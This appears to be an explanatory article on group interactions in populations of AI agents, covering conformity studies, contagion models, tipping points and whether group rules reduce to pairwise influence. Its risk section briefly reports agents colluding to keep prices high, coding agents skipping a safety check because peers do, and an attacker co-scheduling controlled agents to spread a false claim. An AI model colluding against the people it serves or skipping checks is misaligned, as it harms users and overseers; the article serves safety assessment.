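# Group interactions beyond pairs in populations of AI agents

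## Pairs, groups and the risks in question

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly plans a step, acts through software tools and takes in the result. An agent population is a set of agents that receive one another's outputs through messages, votes, shared files or prices. An analyst can try to predict what a population will do by measuring how each agent affects each other agent and combining the results. This works as long as agents respond to each peer separately. If they respond to combinations of peers, the analyst has to study whole groups, which takes more tests and more complicated models.

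Suppose three agents, A, B and C, check invoices before payment. A has marked an invoice as fraudulent and will drop that answer only if both B and C object. A tester examines A with one peer at a time. A keeps its answer when B objects, and does the same when C objects in a separate session. Even after repeating these sessions a thousand times, the tester will record zero influence for each of B and C, although in the full team their two objections together overturn A's answer every time.

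Let x be 1 if B objects and 0 if not, and let y be the same for C. The tester's model gives the probability that A drops its answer as a + bx + cy. Fitting the model to the one-peer sessions sets a, b and c to zero, so it predicts that A will keep its answer when both object. A's actual rule is the product xy, which equals 1 only when both object, and the tester never ran that case. Putting all three agents in the same session does not help by itself, because the product is still zero if C agrees with A.

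The invoice team is invented, but some real models behave similarly. Gu, Cao and Zhu (2026), in *Same Contacts, Different Rooms*, assigned debating positions to eleven small language models, showed them arguments from up to six opponents and measured how far each model moved toward the opponents' side. The shifts are in log-odds, a scale on which 0.7 roughly doubles the odds. For MiniCPM5-2B, one opponent produced an average shift of −0.1, which is close to zero, while two produced 0.9 and six produced 3.0. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first opponent produced a shift of 1.3, and five more together added only about 0.2. Tests with a single opponent would therefore find practically no influence on MiniCPM5-2B, and adding up single-opponent results for Qwen3.5-4B would greatly exaggerate a group's influence on it.

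Models often yield to a unanimous group. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that, on average across 23 models, a unanimous wrong group made a model abandon its own correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of free-form factual questions. These figures compare a unanimous group with no peers at all, so they do not show how often a single disagreeing peer would have changed the model's answer.

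### Terms

A pairwise model treats each agent's behaviour as the result of separate influences from individual other agents. In a group interaction, the influence on an agent depends on the combined state of two or more others and is not the sum of their separate effects. Network scientists usually use the term "higher-order interaction", but they define it differently. *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (Battiston, Cencetti and colleagues, 2020) includes any interaction among three or more elements. *Collective dynamics on higher-order networks* (Battiston, Bick and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for interactions that couple more than two elements nonlinearly, which is closer to the meaning needed here. For example, five agents in one chat do not have a group interaction in this sense if each adds a fixed amount to the others' opinions, regardless of who else is present.

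A group's effect should be compared with what its members' separate influences would produce together, which can differ from the sum of their probabilities. Suppose that each of two peers has an independent 30% chance of passing on a behaviour. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. An analyst who added the percentages would expect 60% and wrongly conclude that the peers had affected each other's influence.

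Spread of this kind, in which one exposure can be enough, is called simple contagion. Complex contagion needs reinforcement from several sources. Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2017), in *Complex Contagions*, give infectious disease as the typical example of simple contagion. Their example of complex contagion is physicians who held back from a new medical technology until they had seen several colleagues use it. They also note that repeated contact with one person can make a simple contagion more likely to pass, but a complex one requires contact with several people. A's rule is complex by that standard, because ten objections from B have no effect, while one from B and one from C are enough. A tester therefore has to vary the number of sources as well as the number of messages. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same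 distinction to language-model agents, and cites earlier evidence that their beliefs change in a threshold-like way as the number of disagreeing neighbours grows.

A hypergraph is a network whose links, called hyperedges, can each join any number of agents, so a meeting of five agents is one link. Replacing every hyperedge with links between all pairs of its members gives an ordinary network, called the projected network, but loses information. In an example from Battiston and colleagues, five nodes have one three-way interaction (a, b and c) and three two-way interactions (a with d, d with c, and c with e). The projected network has six links, in which a, c and d form a triangle just as a, b and c do, although only a, b and c interacted as a three. Nobody can recover the original list of interactions from those six links. A log of agent activity that stores only sender and receiver loses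 the same information about groups.

Llabrés, Toral and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducibility of higher-order to pairwise interactions* that the rule by which agents change state determines whether an interaction is a group interaction, on hypergraphs and ordinary networks alike. For example, an agent on an ordinary network follows a group rule if it switches only when all its neighbours disagree with it. In *When higher-order interactions matter*, Arenas, Battiston and Gabrielli (2026) also distinguish the form of the network from the form of the rule. An assessor therefore needs evidence of who was present and of how agents respond to those present.

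### Population size, several peers and meeting format

Researchers use "group size" for several different things, and three claims tend to run together as a result.

One claim is that outcomes change with population size, the total number of agents. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) reports such changes in a game where agents met only in pairs, and uses "group size" in its title to mean population size. Chance events early on can decide the outcome in a small population but tend to average out in a large one. Because this alone can change the result, an effect of population size is not evidence of group interaction.

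A different claim is that an agent's reaction to several peers is not the sum of its reactions to each. In the invoice team, the number of objectors matters, but which peers are present can also matter. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave twelve models questions they had answered correctly alone, together with seven scripted answers from peers with group labels. When all seven peers were wrong and shared the model's group label, the model switched to their answer in 16.7% of trials on average. When one of the seven instead gave the correct answer under the other group's label, the rate rose to 21.4%. When the wrong majority also belonged to the other group, the same correct outsider made little difference (7.6% without it, 8.3% with it). No single figure for that peer's influence fits both results. Most of these label effects disappeared when the models reasoned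 in writing before answering, so they may be weaker in agents that routinely do so.

The number of peers an agent sees can also differ from the number of agents that exist. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked a model whether it would share a social media post, given how many of the accounts it followed had done so. With 2 sharers among 10 accounts, the model shared the post with a probability of at most 1%. With 20 among 100, the same fraction, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. A test that shows an agent ten peers may therefore poorly predict its behaviour when it sees a hundred, even if the population stays the same size.

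The remaining claim is that how contacts are grouped into meetings matters. In one of their designs, Gu and colleagues had five agents meet either three times all together or once in each of the ten possible trios. Every pair meets three times under both schedules, so even a projected network that counts contacts is identical. The agents' responses still typically differed between the schedules by 7 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. This does not show that every agent follows a rule like A's. When the researchers reshuffled who shared a trio with whom, a rule that added up peers' influences within each trio, at a fixed discount, explained 76% of the effect for one model. The effect of meeting format and agents' reactions to several peers therefore need separate tests.

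Only the last two claims, about reactions to several peers and about meeting format, concern group interactions. An assessor who confuses group interactions with population size may build an unnecessary group model after seeing different outcomes with 10 and with 1,000 agents, or wrongly conclude that a model of pairs is enough after seeing no difference.

### The case for testing agents together

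The general argument for testing agents together holds even without group interactions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a Gradient Institute report supported by the Australian government, that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". In one of their hypothetical examples, a forecasting agent misreads a chart and reports demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500. A purchasing agent then orders materials for the larger number, a planning agent rearranges the factory and a logistics agent books the trucks. These three agents each handle their own task sensibly, given their input. But the error passes from one agent to the next, so a tester who checked each linked pair could find it.

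Experiments also support the general claim. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026), agents decided whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts. They judged two alerts similarly in isolation, but their judgments of the two diverged sharply once they interacted. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents had to pool facts to find the better of two options. Groups running the company's Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups running the other models between 17% and 36%, while a single agent with all the facts came near 100%. These results are good reasons to distrust tests of single agents, but they are weaker evidence against pairwise tests because neither comparison separates the effect of a whole group from the combined effects of its pairs.

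Joint tests also need a baseline for how often agents behave alike without influencing one another. In one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents that came online at the same time chose the same name for a code branch. Copies of one model often make the same choice in similar situations, and an observer could easily mistake this for conformity. Some joint tests are also impossible for any one assessor to run alone. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that failures can arise between agents of different organisations, where no single organisation's controls apply.

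### What a pairwise safety test would miss

Norm lock-in happens when a population settles on a convention and keeps it after the reason for it has gone or a better convention has appeared. For instance, coding agents might all skip a slow safety check because the others skip it. A test with one peer shows whether a single dissenter can change an agent's practice. It would miss an agent that changes only when several peers do, so it would also miss any tipping point, the share of adopters beyond which a practice spreads by itself.

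Cascading errors begin when one agent makes a mistake or cheats, and others accept the result and pass it on. Pairwise tests can catch chains like the one in the supply-chain example, but not an error that an agent rejects when it comes from one colleague and accepts when it comes from two. Adding up pairwise effects can also overstate the danger in larger meetings. Gu and colleagues estimated that four peers had only 1.16 to 1.28 times the total influence of two.

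Agents collude when they coordinate against the interests of the people they serve or deal with, for example by keeping prices high. Anthropic observed collusion among three to eight agents in a pricing game. An agent's choice to hold its price may depend on what all its rivals do at once, since one seller that undercuts the rest can spoil the arrangement. In a test with two sellers, each has only one rival, so the test never covers the case where one rival holds its price and another cuts it. Larger markets might therefore be safer than the test suggests, or they might be riskier if agents follow a high price only when several rivals already charge it.

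### The order of work

An assessor who has to decide whether pairs are enough can proceed as follows.

1. Choose a model. This means fixing what counts as an agent's state (an answer, a practice, a price) and writing down a candidate rule for how peers change it.
2. Check whether the model reduces to pairs. Llabrés and colleagues proved that a broad class of group rules has an exact pairwise equivalent, though the strength of each link may then have to vary with the current states of the agents. A reduction of that sort exists on paper without making the work any easier.
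3. Measure the response function: the probability that an agent adopts a behaviour, given how many of its peers have adopted it. The test should show the agent as many peers as it will meet in use, and should include the combinations that one-peer sessions leave out.
4. Test meeting formats while keeping the number of contacts between each pair fixed.
5. Examine records of what the agents did in practice. This step depends on logs that list everyone present at each exchange.
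6. Judge norm lock-in, cascading errors and collusion one by one. The same population may need a group model for one of them and not for the others.

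## How agreement between several peers can create a tipping point

If agents yield only when two peers agree, like A in the invoice team, whether a false claim spreads depends on how often an undecided agent meets two believers at once. Such meetings become more common as the number of believers grows, and this feedback can create a tipping point. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2018) built one of the simplest models of it in *Simplicial models of social contagion*, and a lot of later work builds on their model.

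In the simplicial contagion model, each agent either has adopted a behaviour or has not. One adopter can convert another agent, as in an ordinary epidemic model. When two agents in a group of three have adopted, they also exert a joint influence on the third, in addition to their individual influences. The model is named after the simplicial complex, a mathematical structure in which every group of three also contains its three pairs, so group influence always adds to pair influence.

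### The equation

Let r be the share of agents that have adopted. In the mean-field version, which replaces each agent's particular surroundings with the population average, r changes at the rate

dr/dt = −μr + b1 k1 r(1 − r) + b2 k2 r²(1 − r)

- −μr is the loss. Each adopter gives the behaviour up at rate μ.
- b1 k1 r(1 − r) is the gain through single peers. A share 1 − r has not adopted. Each of these agents has k1 contacts, a fraction r of those contacts are adopters, and each adopter converts the agent at rate b1.
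- b2 k2 r²(1 − r) is the gain through groups. Each agent belongs to k2 groups of three. Both of the other members are adopters with probability r × r, and such a group converts the agent at an additional rate b2.

The group interaction is in the r². If b2 is zero, a pairwise model remains.

Two ratios are enough to describe the outcome. L1 = b1 k1/μ is the number of agents that one adopter would convert by itself before giving up, when almost no other agents have adopted. L2 = b2 k2/μ is the strength of group influence relative to μ, the rate at which adopters give up.

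The share stops changing where dr/dt is zero. One such fixed point is r = 0. For any other, dividing the equation by μr leaves

(L1 + L2 r)(1 − r) = 1

which is the quadratic L2 r² − (L2 − L1) r + (1 − L1) = 0, with solutions

r = [L2 − L1 ± √((L1 + L2)² − 4 L2)] / (2 L2)

These solutions are real only if L1 is at least 2√L2 − L2. When L1 equals that limit, the two solutions coincide at r = 1 − 1/√L2, which is positive only if L2 is above 1.

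If L2 is 1 or less, the behaviour dies out whenever L1 is below 1. As L1 rises past 1, the lasting share of adopters grows smoothly from zero, as in a pairwise model. Physicists call this a continuous transition.

If L2 is above 1, the transition is discontinuous. When L1 passes 2√L2 − L2, a lasting state appears in which a substantial share has adopted, with no lasting state between it and zero. While L1 is between that limit and 1, the equation has three fixed points: zero, a lower solution and an upper solution. Below the lower solution, losses exceed gains and r falls to zero. Between the two solutions, gains exceed losses and r rises to the upper one, and from above the upper solution r falls back to it. The population is therefore bistable, and the lower solution is the critical mass. Once L1 is above 1, any seed can grow. If L2 is 4 or more, the lower limit is zero or negative, and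 groups can sustain the behaviour even if a lone peer never converts anyone.

Iacopini and colleagues checked the equation against simulations with 2,000 agents. The equation gives a critical mass of 20% and a stable level of 50% for L1 = 0.75 and L2 = 2.5, and simulated runs that began with different shares of adopters separated at about that critical mass. They found the same pattern on networks built from records of face-to-face contact in a workplace, a conference, a hospital and a high school. The transition was continuous when L2 was 0.8, and a bistable region appeared when L2 was 2.

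### An invented team of twelve

Suppose twelve agents review claims. Each round, a scheduler randomly splits them into four groups of three. An undecided agent accepts a particular false claim with probability 0.05 if one of the other two agents in its group endorses it, and 0.6 if both do. A separate check against source records makes each believer drop the claim with probability 0.15 per round.

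Each agent has two peers (k1 = 2) and one group (k2 = 1) per round. A single peer's influence is b1 = 0.05. Two endorsements together have an influence of 0.6, but would have only 0.10 if their separate effects added up, so the extra group influence is b2 = 0.6 − 0.10 = 0.5. Multiplying each influence by its count and dividing by the correction probability of 0.15 gives L1 = (2 × 0.05)/0.15 = 0.667 and L2 = (1 × 0.5)/0.15 = 3.33.

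The lower limit for L1 is 2√3.33 − 3.33 = 0.318. The team's L1 of 0.667 is between that limit and 1, so the team is bistable. The quadratic simplifies to 10r² − 8r + 1 = 0, and its solutions are a critical mass of about 15.5% and a stable level of about 64.5%.

A pairwise model fitted to one-peer tests would give two endorsements a probability of 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, less than a sixth of the real 0.6. The table compares the two models, with all flows as percentages of the population per round.

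| Share believing | Newly convinced, group model | Newly convinced, pairwise model | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.35 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| 15.5% | 2.33 | 1.31 | 2.33 |
| 30% | 5.25 | 2.08 | 4.50 |
| 64.5% | 9.67 | 2.25 | 9.67 |
| 80% | 8.00 | 1.57 | 12.00 |

In the pairwise model, corrections always outnumber new believers, and the number of believers falls by at least 5% a round whatever their share of the team. The model therefore predicts that the claim always dies out, even if every agent believes it at first. In the group model, a claim that starts with 30% of the agents spreads to nearly two thirds. Both models predict a decline when the share is 10%, so the tester could not tell which one is right by watching a few small outbreaks fade.

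The same numbers illustrate hysteresis. With everything else fixed, any seed grows when the correction probability is below 0.10, and every outbreak dies when it is above 0.18. If the probability falls from 0.15 to 0.09 for a while, a single believer can start an outbreak that reaches about 82% of the agents. Restoring the probability to 0.15 lowers the share only to 64.5%, although 0.15 was enough to stop small outbreaks before. To clear the claim, the operator has to raise the probability above 0.18 or directly remove enough believers to bring the share below the critical mass. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* also reports hysteresis in simulated networks of language-model agents.

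### Two or three believers among twelve

In a team of twelve agents, a critical mass of 15.5% is 1.86 agents. This threshold is only a rough guide for such a small team, so it doesn't establish that two initial believers would tip the team and one would not. Kiss, Iacopini and colleagues (2023) proved in *Insights from exact social contagion dynamics on networks with higher-order structures* that, in a population where everyone can meet everyone, the mean-field equation becomes exact only as the number of agents grows without limit.

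Part of the error comes from how the equation counts pairs. With two believers in the team, it gives an undecided agent a (2/12)², or 2.8%, chance of meeting both. But the agent draws its two peers from the eleven others, and only one of the 55 possible pairs consists of the two believers, so the true chance is 1.8%. The expected number of new believers per round is then 0.27, against 0.30 expected corrections, so the number of believers is slightly more likely to fall than to rise. With three believers, the team can expect 0.49 new believers and 0.45 corrections per round. The balance point for this team therefore lies between two and three believers.

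Luck matters more than this correction. Guo, Shen and Chen (2023), in *Epidemic extinction in a simplicial susceptible-infected-susceptible model*, describe a finite population by the rates at which the number of adopters goes up or down by one. In the invented team, with n believers, the upward rate is (12 − n) × n(n + 1)/220 and the downward rate is 0.15n. If beliefs change one at a time at these rates, the chance of reaching eight believers (about the stable level) before the claim dies out is:

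- 11% from one initial believer
- 27% from two
- 45% from three
- 61% from four

A belief that 25% of agents hold at the start would spread almost every time in a very large population, but in a group of twelve, where 25% is only three agents, it fails more often than it succeeds.

Guo and colleagues point out that chance also makes the adopted state only metastable in any finite population, because a run of losses will eventually leave no adopters. Under the same approximation, the invented team would take about 90 rounds on average to go from eight believers to none. The expected time grows exponentially with population size, so in a large population the claim could last longer than the system would realistically run.

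The early spread of a belief also depends on whether the initial believers meet together. If the scheduler happens to put two of them in the same meeting, they convince an average of 0.6 new agents in the first round, compared with 0.2 if they are in separate meetings. An attacker who controls two agents and can influence the schedule could therefore triple their initial effect by keeping them together.

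For a team of this size, an assessor should repeat the run many times and report how often the claim takes over from each starting number of agents who hold it, because a single critical mass would be misleading. *Indirect tipping* (2026) supports this for language-model agents that choose between competing conventions. The size of the committed minority needed to overturn a convention varied with the population size, the model and the two conventions involved. It was stable only in large populations and could differ substantially between runs in small ones. The paper builds on a model by Flint and colleagues in which agents met only in pairs and remembered past meetings, so a critical mass alone does not prove that agents interact in groups.

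### Larger groups and other thresholds

Many meetings have more than three members, and an agent need not wait for all the others to agree. In *Social contagion models on hypergraphs*, Ferraz de Arruda, Petri and Moreno (2019) gave each group, or hyperedge, a critical number of adopters. The group has no effect until it reaches that number, after which every remaining member converts at the same fixed rate. A group of five might need two adopters or four. If the critical number is one less than the size of the group, the rule matches that of Iacopini and colleagues, in which the group can convert a member only when all the others have adopted.

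In *Social contagion on higher-order structures*, Barrat, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues (2021) describe a population of 1,000 agents, each with five pair contacts, plus one group that contains everybody. The AI counterpart would be agents that message a few partners and also read a shared board, which affects them only once half the population has adopted a behaviour. Agents give up the behaviour at rate 1, each pair contact transmits it at rate λ, and the large group, when active, adds about 10λ to the rate at which each remaining agent adopts. If λ rises slowly from zero, the behaviour starts to spread through pair contacts alone at 0.2. At 0.4, half the population has adopted, the large group becomes active, and adoption jumps from 50% to about 85%. If λ then falls again, the formulas predict that adoption will collapse at about 0.08, a fifth of the value that triggered the jump.

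The threshold inside a group can differ widely from the critical mass of a population. In the invented team, the strong effect sets in when two of the three members of a meeting believe, which is 67% of the meeting, while the population's critical mass is 15.5%. Random grouping produces some meetings with two believers long before believers are common overall. Ferraz de Arruda, Petri and Moreno use a similar idea to reconcile experiments on people, some of which found a critical mass of about 10% and others 30–40%. They suggest that single groups may tip at 30–40% while a population of overlapping groups tips near 10%. This hypothesis fits the numbers, but they did not test it on the experiments. An assessor of AI agents therefore cannot infer a population's critical mass directly from a threshold measured in one meeting.

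Kiss and colleagues found that influence from groups of four can create two stable levels of adoption besides zero. *Higher-order contagion processes in 3.99 dimensions* (2025) concludes that groups of three drive the abrupt transition and that the terms for larger groups become irrelevant at large scale. The results are compatible, since groups of four may affect how many stable levels exist without being needed for an abrupt transition. Testing meetings of three first is reasonable if time is short, but it could miss an intermediate level of adoption at which a claim stops spreading.

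Meeting in groups does not guarantee a tipping point. Barrat and colleagues report that bistability disappears if a single adopter is enough to activate the whole group. This would happen, for example, if one agent's post to a channel convinced each reader independently of the others. The claim may spread very fast, but it does not need to reach a critical mass first.

### Why small seeds fail

Group influence is almost absent when believers are rare. If 1% of a large population believes the claim, an undecided agent in a meeting of three faces exactly one believer about 2% of the time and two believers 0.01% of the time. With the invented team's acceptance probabilities, lone endorsements produce about sixteen times as many conversions as double ones. Near r = 0 the r² term becomes negligible, so whether a tiny seed grows depends only on whether L1 is above 1. Barrat and colleagues reach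 the same conclusion for networks whose members have very different numbers of contacts. In their review *Contagion dynamics on higher-order networks*, Ferraz de Arruda, Aleta and Moreno (2024) add that a behaviour that spreads only through groups can hardly get started, but that groups speed up the spread of a behaviour once pair contacts have established it.

A need for reinforcement can therefore protect a population against one agent's stray error, but it can also make an error that several agents make at the start more dangerous. Suppose a second team's agents accept the claim with probability 0.1 after one endorsement and 0.19 after two, as they would if each endorsement acted independently. L1 is then 1.33, and in a large population even a tiny seed tends to grow, up to a stable level of about 24%. The original invented team resists a tiny seed, but a seed above the critical mass grows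 to 64.5%. Copies of one model often make the same mistake, so AI teams may commonly start with several agents in error, even without an attacker.

*Control of Harmful Information Spreading on Adaptive Higher-Order Networks via Group Dissolution* (2026) models a platform that breaks up groups to stop harmful information from spreading. Stronger group reinforcement widened the range of infection rates at which breaking up groups could eradicate the information. Above a critical infection rate, however, even unlimited breaking up of groups could not eradicate it.

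### Where the assumptions can fail for AI agents

The equation assumes random mixing, fixed rates and identical agents. Ferraz de Arruda, Aleta and Moreno note that researchers have tested few such models against data, so an assessor has no general evidence that these simplifications are harmless.

Mean-field thresholds assume random mixing, but AI agents often work in fixed teams, or under a controller program that keeps assigning the same agents to the same task. *Group dynamics shape contagion onsets and multistable active phases under collective reinforcement* (Lamata-Otín, Malizia and colleagues, 2026) models agents that switch between groups at an adjustable rate. If separate groups never change, a behaviour cannot spread through the population. If they are constantly reshuffled, the mean-field threshold applies. At intermediate rates, strong reinforcement can let a small seed grow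 more easily than under random mixing, probably because a believer has time to convert one colleague and the two can then convert the third. If two believers count twelve times as much as one, as in the invented team, the paper's formula for groups of three lets a tiny seed grow at single-peer rates up to about 18% below the mean-field requirement. For groups with the sizes and turnover of real human contacts, however, the paper finds that an abrupt transition needs much stronger reinforcement than earlier models had suggested. An assessor who assumes random mixing may therefore underestimate the risk from small seeds and overestimate the chance of a sudden jump.

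Overlap between private contacts and meetings has a similar double effect. *Nested hyperedges promote the onset of collective transitions but suppress explosive behavior* (Malizia, Guzmán and colleagues, 2026) compares pair contacts inside groups of three with pair contacts that lead elsewhere. When the pairs lay inside the groups, the behaviour took hold at lower infection rates, but the bistable region shrank and in some cases vanished, because both kinds of influence reached the same few agents. Agents that privately message only members of their own meeting would have this kind of overlap.

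In *Loops, not groups*, Keating and Hébert-Dufresne (2025) dispute that groups cause abrupt transitions. In their model, each adopter has one chance to pass the behaviour on, and a second exposure within a group of three can be much more persuasive than the first. When they strengthened the second exposure only when one adopter in the group had converted the other, the transition stayed continuous. It became discontinuous when they strengthened exposures from two adopters who had each picked up the behaviour outside the group. Their adopters never become undecided again, so this does not refute the result of Iacopini and colleagues, whose equation treats the states of any two agents as independent. But it does suggest that an assessor of a system with fixed teams could check whether two agents who endorse a claim in a meeting can have picked it up separately, or whether one usually got it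 from the other.

The same problem arises in ordinary networks when agents follow a group rule. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* describes simulations with 30 agents in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours were mostly connected to one another, and in random networks, where they mostly were not. On average, 67% of agents ended up believing a claim of borderline plausibility in the clustered networks and 43% in the random ones, although the average number of neighbours was the same in both. A mean-field equation that contains only the number of neighbours would predict the same result for the two.

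**Fixed rates.** In the same experiments, one small model needed endorsements from three of ten peers to accept a plausible claim when the endorsers were experts, and from more than nine when they were unreliable. Values of b1 and b2 measured for one claim may therefore be wrong for the next. The rate at which agents give up a belief can also depend on their peers. Suppose that in the invented team the check works with probability 0.05 instead of 0.15 on a believer whose two peers both believe the claim. The critical mass falls only slightly, from 15.5% to 14.6%, but the stable level rises from 64.5% to 85%. A tester who measures only how agents acquire a belief would miss this effect.

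System prompts alone can make copies of one model respond very differently. In those experiments, agents with a credulous persona adopted a claim after a single endorsement, while agents with a hardened persona never did. *Multi-group SIS Epidemics with Simplicial and Higher-Order Interactions* (2020) proves that bistability also occurs in populations of several unlike groups, so a tipping point does not require identical agents, although its position depends on how they differ. If two of the twelve invented agents never accept the claim, the mean-field equation has no stable level above zero, and the claim dies out however many agents accept it at the start. If instead two of them accept it with probability 0.6 after a single endorsement, L1 rises to 1.89 and small seeds no longer die out.

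## When a group rule can be rewritten as pairwise influence

The simplicial contagion model has a separate term for groups, which would be unnecessary if influences between pairs could produce the same behaviour. Llabrés and colleagues proved that they can for a broad class of group rules. Their theorem is the main theoretical challenge to the idea that group interactions require hypergraphs. How much the pairwise version helps an assessor depends on whether each link keeps a fixed strength or changes with the agents' current states.

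### From a group rule to a copying rule

The theorem is about agents with two possible states, such as approving or rejecting an invoice. Each agent belongs to one or more groups. A single step works as follows.

1. Chance selects one agent, i.
2. Agent i picks one of its groups, each with equal probability.
3. Agent i switches state with probability f(φ), where φ is the fraction of the group's other members that disagree with it.

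The response function f takes the fraction φ of other agents who disagree, instead of their count. When half the others disagree, an agent switches half the time under a linear rule, f(φ) = φ, and a quarter of the time under a squared rule, f(φ) = φ². Under a threshold rule, it switches only if φ reaches some minimum.

Llabrés and colleagues rewrite this process as a weighted form of the voter model, a standard model of opinion change in which an agent picks one neighbour and copies its state. In the weighted form, agent i picks neighbour j with probability w(i,j), and i's weights add up to 1. They call this model pairwise because, once i has picked j, no other agent's state affects what i does.

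To find the weights, they go through i's groups one at a time. Suppose i belongs to κ groups, and n of the d other members of one group disagree with i. Three conditions fix the weights in that group:

- All the weights together equal 1/κ, the probability that i picks this group.
- The weights on disagreeing members add up to f(n/d)/κ. Copying any of these members makes i switch, so this gives the right probability of switching.
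- Members in the same state have equal weights.

Each disagreeing member therefore gets weight f(n/d)/(κn), and each agreeing member gets [1 − f(n/d)]/[κ(d − n)]. If i shares several groups with the same neighbour, that neighbour's weights from those groups are added together. The group model and the copying model then give every agent the same probability of switching in every state of the population, so no one could distinguish them from a record of the agents' states. The third condition is chosen for convenience. Other divisions of the weights also satisfy the first two conditions, so the pairwise version is not unique.

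### Four agents under two rules

In an example from the paper, agent i belongs to three groups, {i,j}, {i,k} and {i,k,l}, each with a total weight of 1/3. Under the linear rule, j gets the full 1/3 from {i,j}. Agents k and l split the 1/3 from {i,k,l} equally, so l gets 1/6. Agent k also gets the full 1/3 from {i,k}, for a total of 1/2. These weights stay the same whatever the agents believe.

The squared rule makes no difference in the two groups of two, because the only other member either agrees (φ = 0) or disagrees (φ = 1), and squaring changes neither value. In the group of three, suppose that k disagrees with i. If l agrees with i, then φ is 1/2, f is 1/4, and k carries a weight of 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 through this group. If l also disagrees, f is 1, and k and l split the full 1/3 equally, with 1/6 each. A change in l's opinion alone therefore doubles the weight k carries through this group.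 The group {i,k} adds a constant 1/3, so k's total weight rises from 5/12 to 1/2.

The table gives i's probability of switching for each set of disagreeing agents. The last column adds up the effects that j, k and l have under the squared rule when each is the only one to disagree.

| Who disagrees with i | Linear rule | Squared rule | Sum of single effects, squared rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| j | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
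| k | 1/2 | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| l | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| j and k | 5/6 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| j and l | 1/2 | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| k and l | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| j, k and l | 1 | 1 | 5/6 |

Under the linear rule, adding the three single effects gives the right value for every other row. Under the squared rule, the sum is too low whenever k and l both disagree with i, because they are the only pair of agents who meet i in the same group.

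Adding probabilities is correct here because i copies only one agent per step, so copying k and copying l are mutually exclusive. Adding them would be wrong for peers who act independently, like the two with a 30% chance each in the earlier example. An assessor has to decide which baseline fits the system before treating a departure from it as a group interaction.

Even agent A's rule in the invoice team can be rewritten exactly as pairwise influence within its meeting of three. When only B objects, A always copies C, who agrees with A, so A keeps its answer. When both object, A copies each of them half the time, so it always drops its answer. The weight A gives B's objection is therefore zero or one half, depending on whether C also objects.

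### Opinions on a continuous scale

An earlier result covers agents whose opinions are numbers, for example an estimated probability that an invoice is fraudulent. Neuhäuser, Mellor and Lambiotte (2019), in *Multi-body Interactions and Non-Linear Consensus Dynamics on Networked Systems*, studied groups of three in which i's opinion x(i) moves towards those of j and k. If the influence is linear, the group changes x(i) at a rate proportional to

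(x(j) − x(i)) + (x(k) − x(i))

Each bracket contains only two agents, so summing over all of i's groups gives an ordinary network in which the weight between i and j is the number of groups they share. Linear influence of this kind therefore always reduces to pairwise influence, however complicated the hypergraph is.

Neuhäuser and colleagues then multiplied the expression by a factor that depends on how far apart the opinions of j and k are, such as exp(−|x(j) − x(k)|), so that peers who agree with each other have more influence. If j and k both hold opinion 1, the factor is 1. If k moves to 0, the factor falls to 0.37, and j's influence on i drops by almost two thirds even though j's opinion has not changed. The equation can still be written as a weighted network, but its weights change as the opinions change, and they regard this as a genuine three-way interaction.

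The nonlinearity also changed the outcome in a simulation of 100 agents, of whom 80 began at 0 and 20 at 1. With linear influence, the average stayed at 0.2. When agreeing peers reinforced each other, the average fell below 0.2, towards the majority's starting value of 0.

### Rules outside the theorem

The mapping of Llabrés and colleagues requires f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, meaning that an agent never switches when its whole group agrees with it and always switches when the whole group disagrees. Language models do not behave like this. In the tests of 23 models described earlier, they usually kept a correct multiple-choice answer when the rest of the group unanimously chose a wrong one. Agents that check source records can also drop a claim that all their peers believe. An analyst can repair the mapping by letting agents copy themselves and adding fictitious agents that never change state,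 but some of the links then correspond to no real contact.

A rule based on the fraction of other members who object can also make wrong predictions. When A meets B alone, B is 100% of the other members, so a rule with f(1) = 1 predicts that A yields, but A keeps its answer. A responds to the number of objectors, so no single function of the fraction describes its behavior in both this meeting and the larger one.

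The theorem also assumes that one agent updates at a time. Llabrés and colleagues point out that if all members of a group update together, as when a team votes and everyone adopts the result, no process that updates one agent per interaction can match the group update exactly. Cozzo (2026), in *Neither graphs nor hypergraphs*, notes that when teams stay together for several rounds, the agents' present states may not be enough to predict what happens next, in which case the model also has to include the current groups.

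### Whether changing weights still count as pairwise

In their 2020 review, Battiston and colleagues wrote that the fundamental limit of networks is that they "capture pairwise interactions only". Peixoto, Peel and colleagues (2026) reject this in *Graphs are maximally expressive for higher-order interactions*. They argue that a link means only that one agent's state may affect another's, and that the rule can combine the states of all an agent's neighbours in any way. Network models of gene regulation have used such rules since 1969. They consider hypergraphs the narrower class, because a hyperedge commits all its members to the same interaction. They use "pairwise" only for rules that are sums of terms with two agents each, so they accept that joint influence exists and dispute only that describing it requires a hypergraph.

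Llabrés and colleagues instead claim that the influence itself can be pairwise. Copying involves only two agents, but under a nonlinear rule the choice of whom to copy depends on everyone else in the group. Arenas and colleagues object that the weights of the resulting network contain the information that the hypergraph held, and that calculating these weights requires knowing each group's composition.

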